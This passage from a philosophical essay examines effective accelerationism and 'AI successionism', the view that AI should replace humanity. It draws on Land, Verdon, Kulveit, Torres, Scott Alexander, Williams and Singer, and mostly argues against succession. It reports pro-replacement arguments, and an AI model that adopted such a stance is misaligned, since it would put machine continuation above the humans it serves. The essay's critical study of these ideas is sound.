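Lê contrasts this with e/acc's promise of technology that improves our lives. Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote in 2023 that the machinery of technology and capital "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Verdon told Manifold that he is "Landian" in regarding capitalism as equivalent to an AI algorithm. He can hold that view of how markets process information without sharing Land's enthusiasm for a world without us.

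Land's argument relies on both a tendency in history and a value. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* objects that the prophecy of extinction "rests on a teleological account", in which history has a fixed goal that justifies it in retrospect. If history has no such goal, Land needs his commitment to inhuman knowledge to explain why extinction would be welcome. But if human beings aren't central to the universe, knowledge isn't either. Caring about truth for its own sake is a value that some humans hold, including Land.

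He also stresses that none of our values will outlast us. In an earlier paper, Lê describes how the philosopher Ray Brassier drew a similar lesson from the eventual death of the solar system. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a good answer to this kind of argument in 1971. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present concerns won't matter then. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) treats Land as the sharpest accelerationist but looks for a moral outlook that "doesn't abandon our own agency".

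### Why the idea appeals, and to whom

Jan Kulveit (2025) thinks we should expect ideas that favor replacing humans with AI to spread whether or not they are true. His essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* starts from the discomfort of believing that AI is advancing fast and may be catastrophic. An engineer who thinks of herself as a good person but fears that her work could kill everyone can quit, persuade herself that the danger is small, or decide that replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. The third option lets her keep both her job and her good opinion of herself, and Kulveit expects culture to produce increasingly appealing versions of it.

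This explanation is plausible, and a survey could check one of its predictions. If discomfort drives the belief, AI developers who think their work is dangerous should hold it more often than those who think their work is safe. Verdon is not a clear example, because he believes catastrophe is unlikely unless people keep dwelling on it. His optimism could also be a way of relieving discomfort, but a theory that explains both fear and optimism this way is hard to test.

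Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that succession would be bad. Comforting beliefs are sometimes true, and the belief that humanity must go on forever comforts people too. Kulveit also raises some direct objections. People who claimed to know where history was going have used that claim to justify atrocities. And we understand consciousness so poorly that replacing humanity could destroy everything of value, with no chance to correct the mistake. The second objection is strong because even someone who would welcome a worthy successor has a reason to wait.

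Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, thinks e/acc has more in common with its opponents than either side admits. In an interview with Marx in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres repeats Hume's objection and then describes a map of ideologies five feet by four. E/acc would be about an inch from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, while critics concerned with AI's present harms would be three feet away. Torres calls the quarrel between e/acc and longtermists a family dispute because both want advanced AI, a merger of humans and machines, and a vast civilization in space.

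Elsewhere Torres distinguishes two meanings of human extinction. Our species could disappear with or without leaving successors. Someone who warns about extinction may object only if there are no successors. A laboratory that promises to prevent human extinction might therefore count a future run by digital minds as success. Torres also argues that a small and mostly Western group of men designed this future, with almost no reference to other traditions, and that it would be a catastrophe for most people even if everything went to plan.

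The map leaves out a difference that matters a great deal for succession. Torres says that e/acc and longtermists disagree "very slightly" about whether to maximize energy use or something like happiness. The two sides may want similar spaceships, but a longtermist who values happiness would regard a galaxy of unfeeling machines as a total loss, while someone who values only captured energy would regard it as a triumph.

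In "Should the Future Be Human?" (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took seriously the idea of AI succeeding humans. He began with reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called Elon Musk a speciesist for wanting humans to stay in charge. Alexander thought that beings other than humans could have value. He could more readily accept a future of AI systems if they were conscious, if they were individuals rather than one merged mind, and if they cared about things like art, science and philosophy. Being intelligent or powerful doesn't guarantee any of these traits.

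He then imagined a fleet of aliens with all these qualities coming to kill us and take over the solar system, and he still thought we would be right to resist. His example separates whether a future would contain valuable lives from whether anyone may kill us to create it. Similarly, a couple who might raise wonderful children in your flat aren't entitled to murder you for it.

### The same test for humanity

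People who oppose replacing humans with AI can also make the mistake Hume identified. "Humans exist and want to continue" is a fact about humans. A tobacco company also exists and tries to stay in business, but we don't conclude that it should. To conclude that humanity should continue, we need a bridge premise that connects the fact to the value judgment.

One widely accepted moral premise is that it is wrong to kill people who want to live. This rules out a violent takeover, but it doesn't show that the human species should last. Suppose that AI systems look after everyone well, and that each couple freely chooses to have only one child. The population would halve each generation, falling from eight billion people to one after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody would have been killed or forced to do anything. Someone who thinks this would still be a terrible loss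 needs a further premise, such as that human life has a value of its own that machines couldn't replace.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler supplied one possible premise in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argued that much of what we do depends on the assumption that other people will live after us. For example, a researcher works on a cancer treatment she may never see completed, because she expects it to help later patients. If she learned there would be no later patients, her work might seem pointless. This gives living people a reason to want humanity to continue. It isn't clear whether machines could take the place of those later people, since they could carry on research in physics but wouldn't need a cancer treatment.

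The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more direct loyalty to humans in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant, so people who care especially about other humans are expressing what matters to them, not what matters to the universe. Williams also denied this was like racism, because racists usually feel a need to invent reasons for skin colour to matter, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" is already a reason for helping someone.

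Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human sided with them, Williams thought it would be appropriate to ask that person which side they were on. Verdon asks people to judge the competition between forms of life as if they weren't part of it. If Williams is right, nobody is in that position, and the laws of physics can't provide it because they contain no preferences.

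The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism", replied that leaders in wars and racial conflicts ask Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", to stop their followers from asking whether their side is right. Neighbours could have asked it of a white South African who opposed apartheid, and he would have been right to ignore them. "She's human" may seem like a reason to us only because we are used to it, since "he's from our tribe" once seemed just as natural.

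Singer's reply shows that loyalty has limits, but it doesn't show that all loyalty is prejudice. Most people think a father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, yet may not steal a kidney from the stranger's daughter to save his own. Loyalty with a similar limit would allow humans to refuse to hand over their world to machines, but not to torture machines that can suffer. It would also allow conscious machines to favour one another. Partiality therefore can't prove that a human future is better than a machine one, but it can explain why humans needn't give way even to superior machines.

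### What each use of the physics implies

If the objections to the thermodynamic value claim are right, each way of using it has a different consequence for succession.

The claim that we have a duty to follow the universe fails without a bridge premise, so it can't establish a duty to build our successors. The most acceptable such premise, that life and mind should continue, gives some support to creating machine minds as insurance in case humans die out, but not to replacing people who are still here. It is also a reason for caution, because a successor that destroyed humanity and then broke down would leave no minds.

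If "good" doesn't mean "captures free energy", a machine civilization isn't better by definition just because it captures more. But rejecting that definition doesn't show that the future should be only for humans. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself has no obvious reason to care whether it occurs in neurons or silicon. So Verdon may be right that the substrate doesn't matter, even though his argument for this fails. In that case, machines that can suffer would have a moral claim on us, but machines that feel nothing would not, however much power they used.

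The prediction that AI will outcompete us could be true, and Hendrycks and Kulveit both take it seriously. If it is, people who want humans to have a future would need to act soon, by negotiating rules or securing legal rights that don't depend on being useful. But the prediction wouldn't show that AI ought to replace us, just as a tenant who learns that a developer wants her building has reason to act, but no reason to conclude that the developer ought to have it.

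As an outlook, e/acc can lead someone to feel awe at a civilization of machines. He can upload his own mind if the technology ever works, just as settlers inspired by Mars can go there without making everyone else leave Earth. But replacing humans with AI would affect everyone, including people who feel no such awe, and they couldn't reconsider afterwards.

Energy use is even less useful as a measure of progress if AI replaces humans. The study of 140 countries could compare energy use with life expectancy and infant mortality because people lived in all of them. If machines took over and doubled the world's energy use, progress by this measure would double, even if no humans remained to live longer or lose fewer children. To judge whether the machines' own lives were going well, we would have to find out whether they had lives, which we can't do by measuring how much energy they use.
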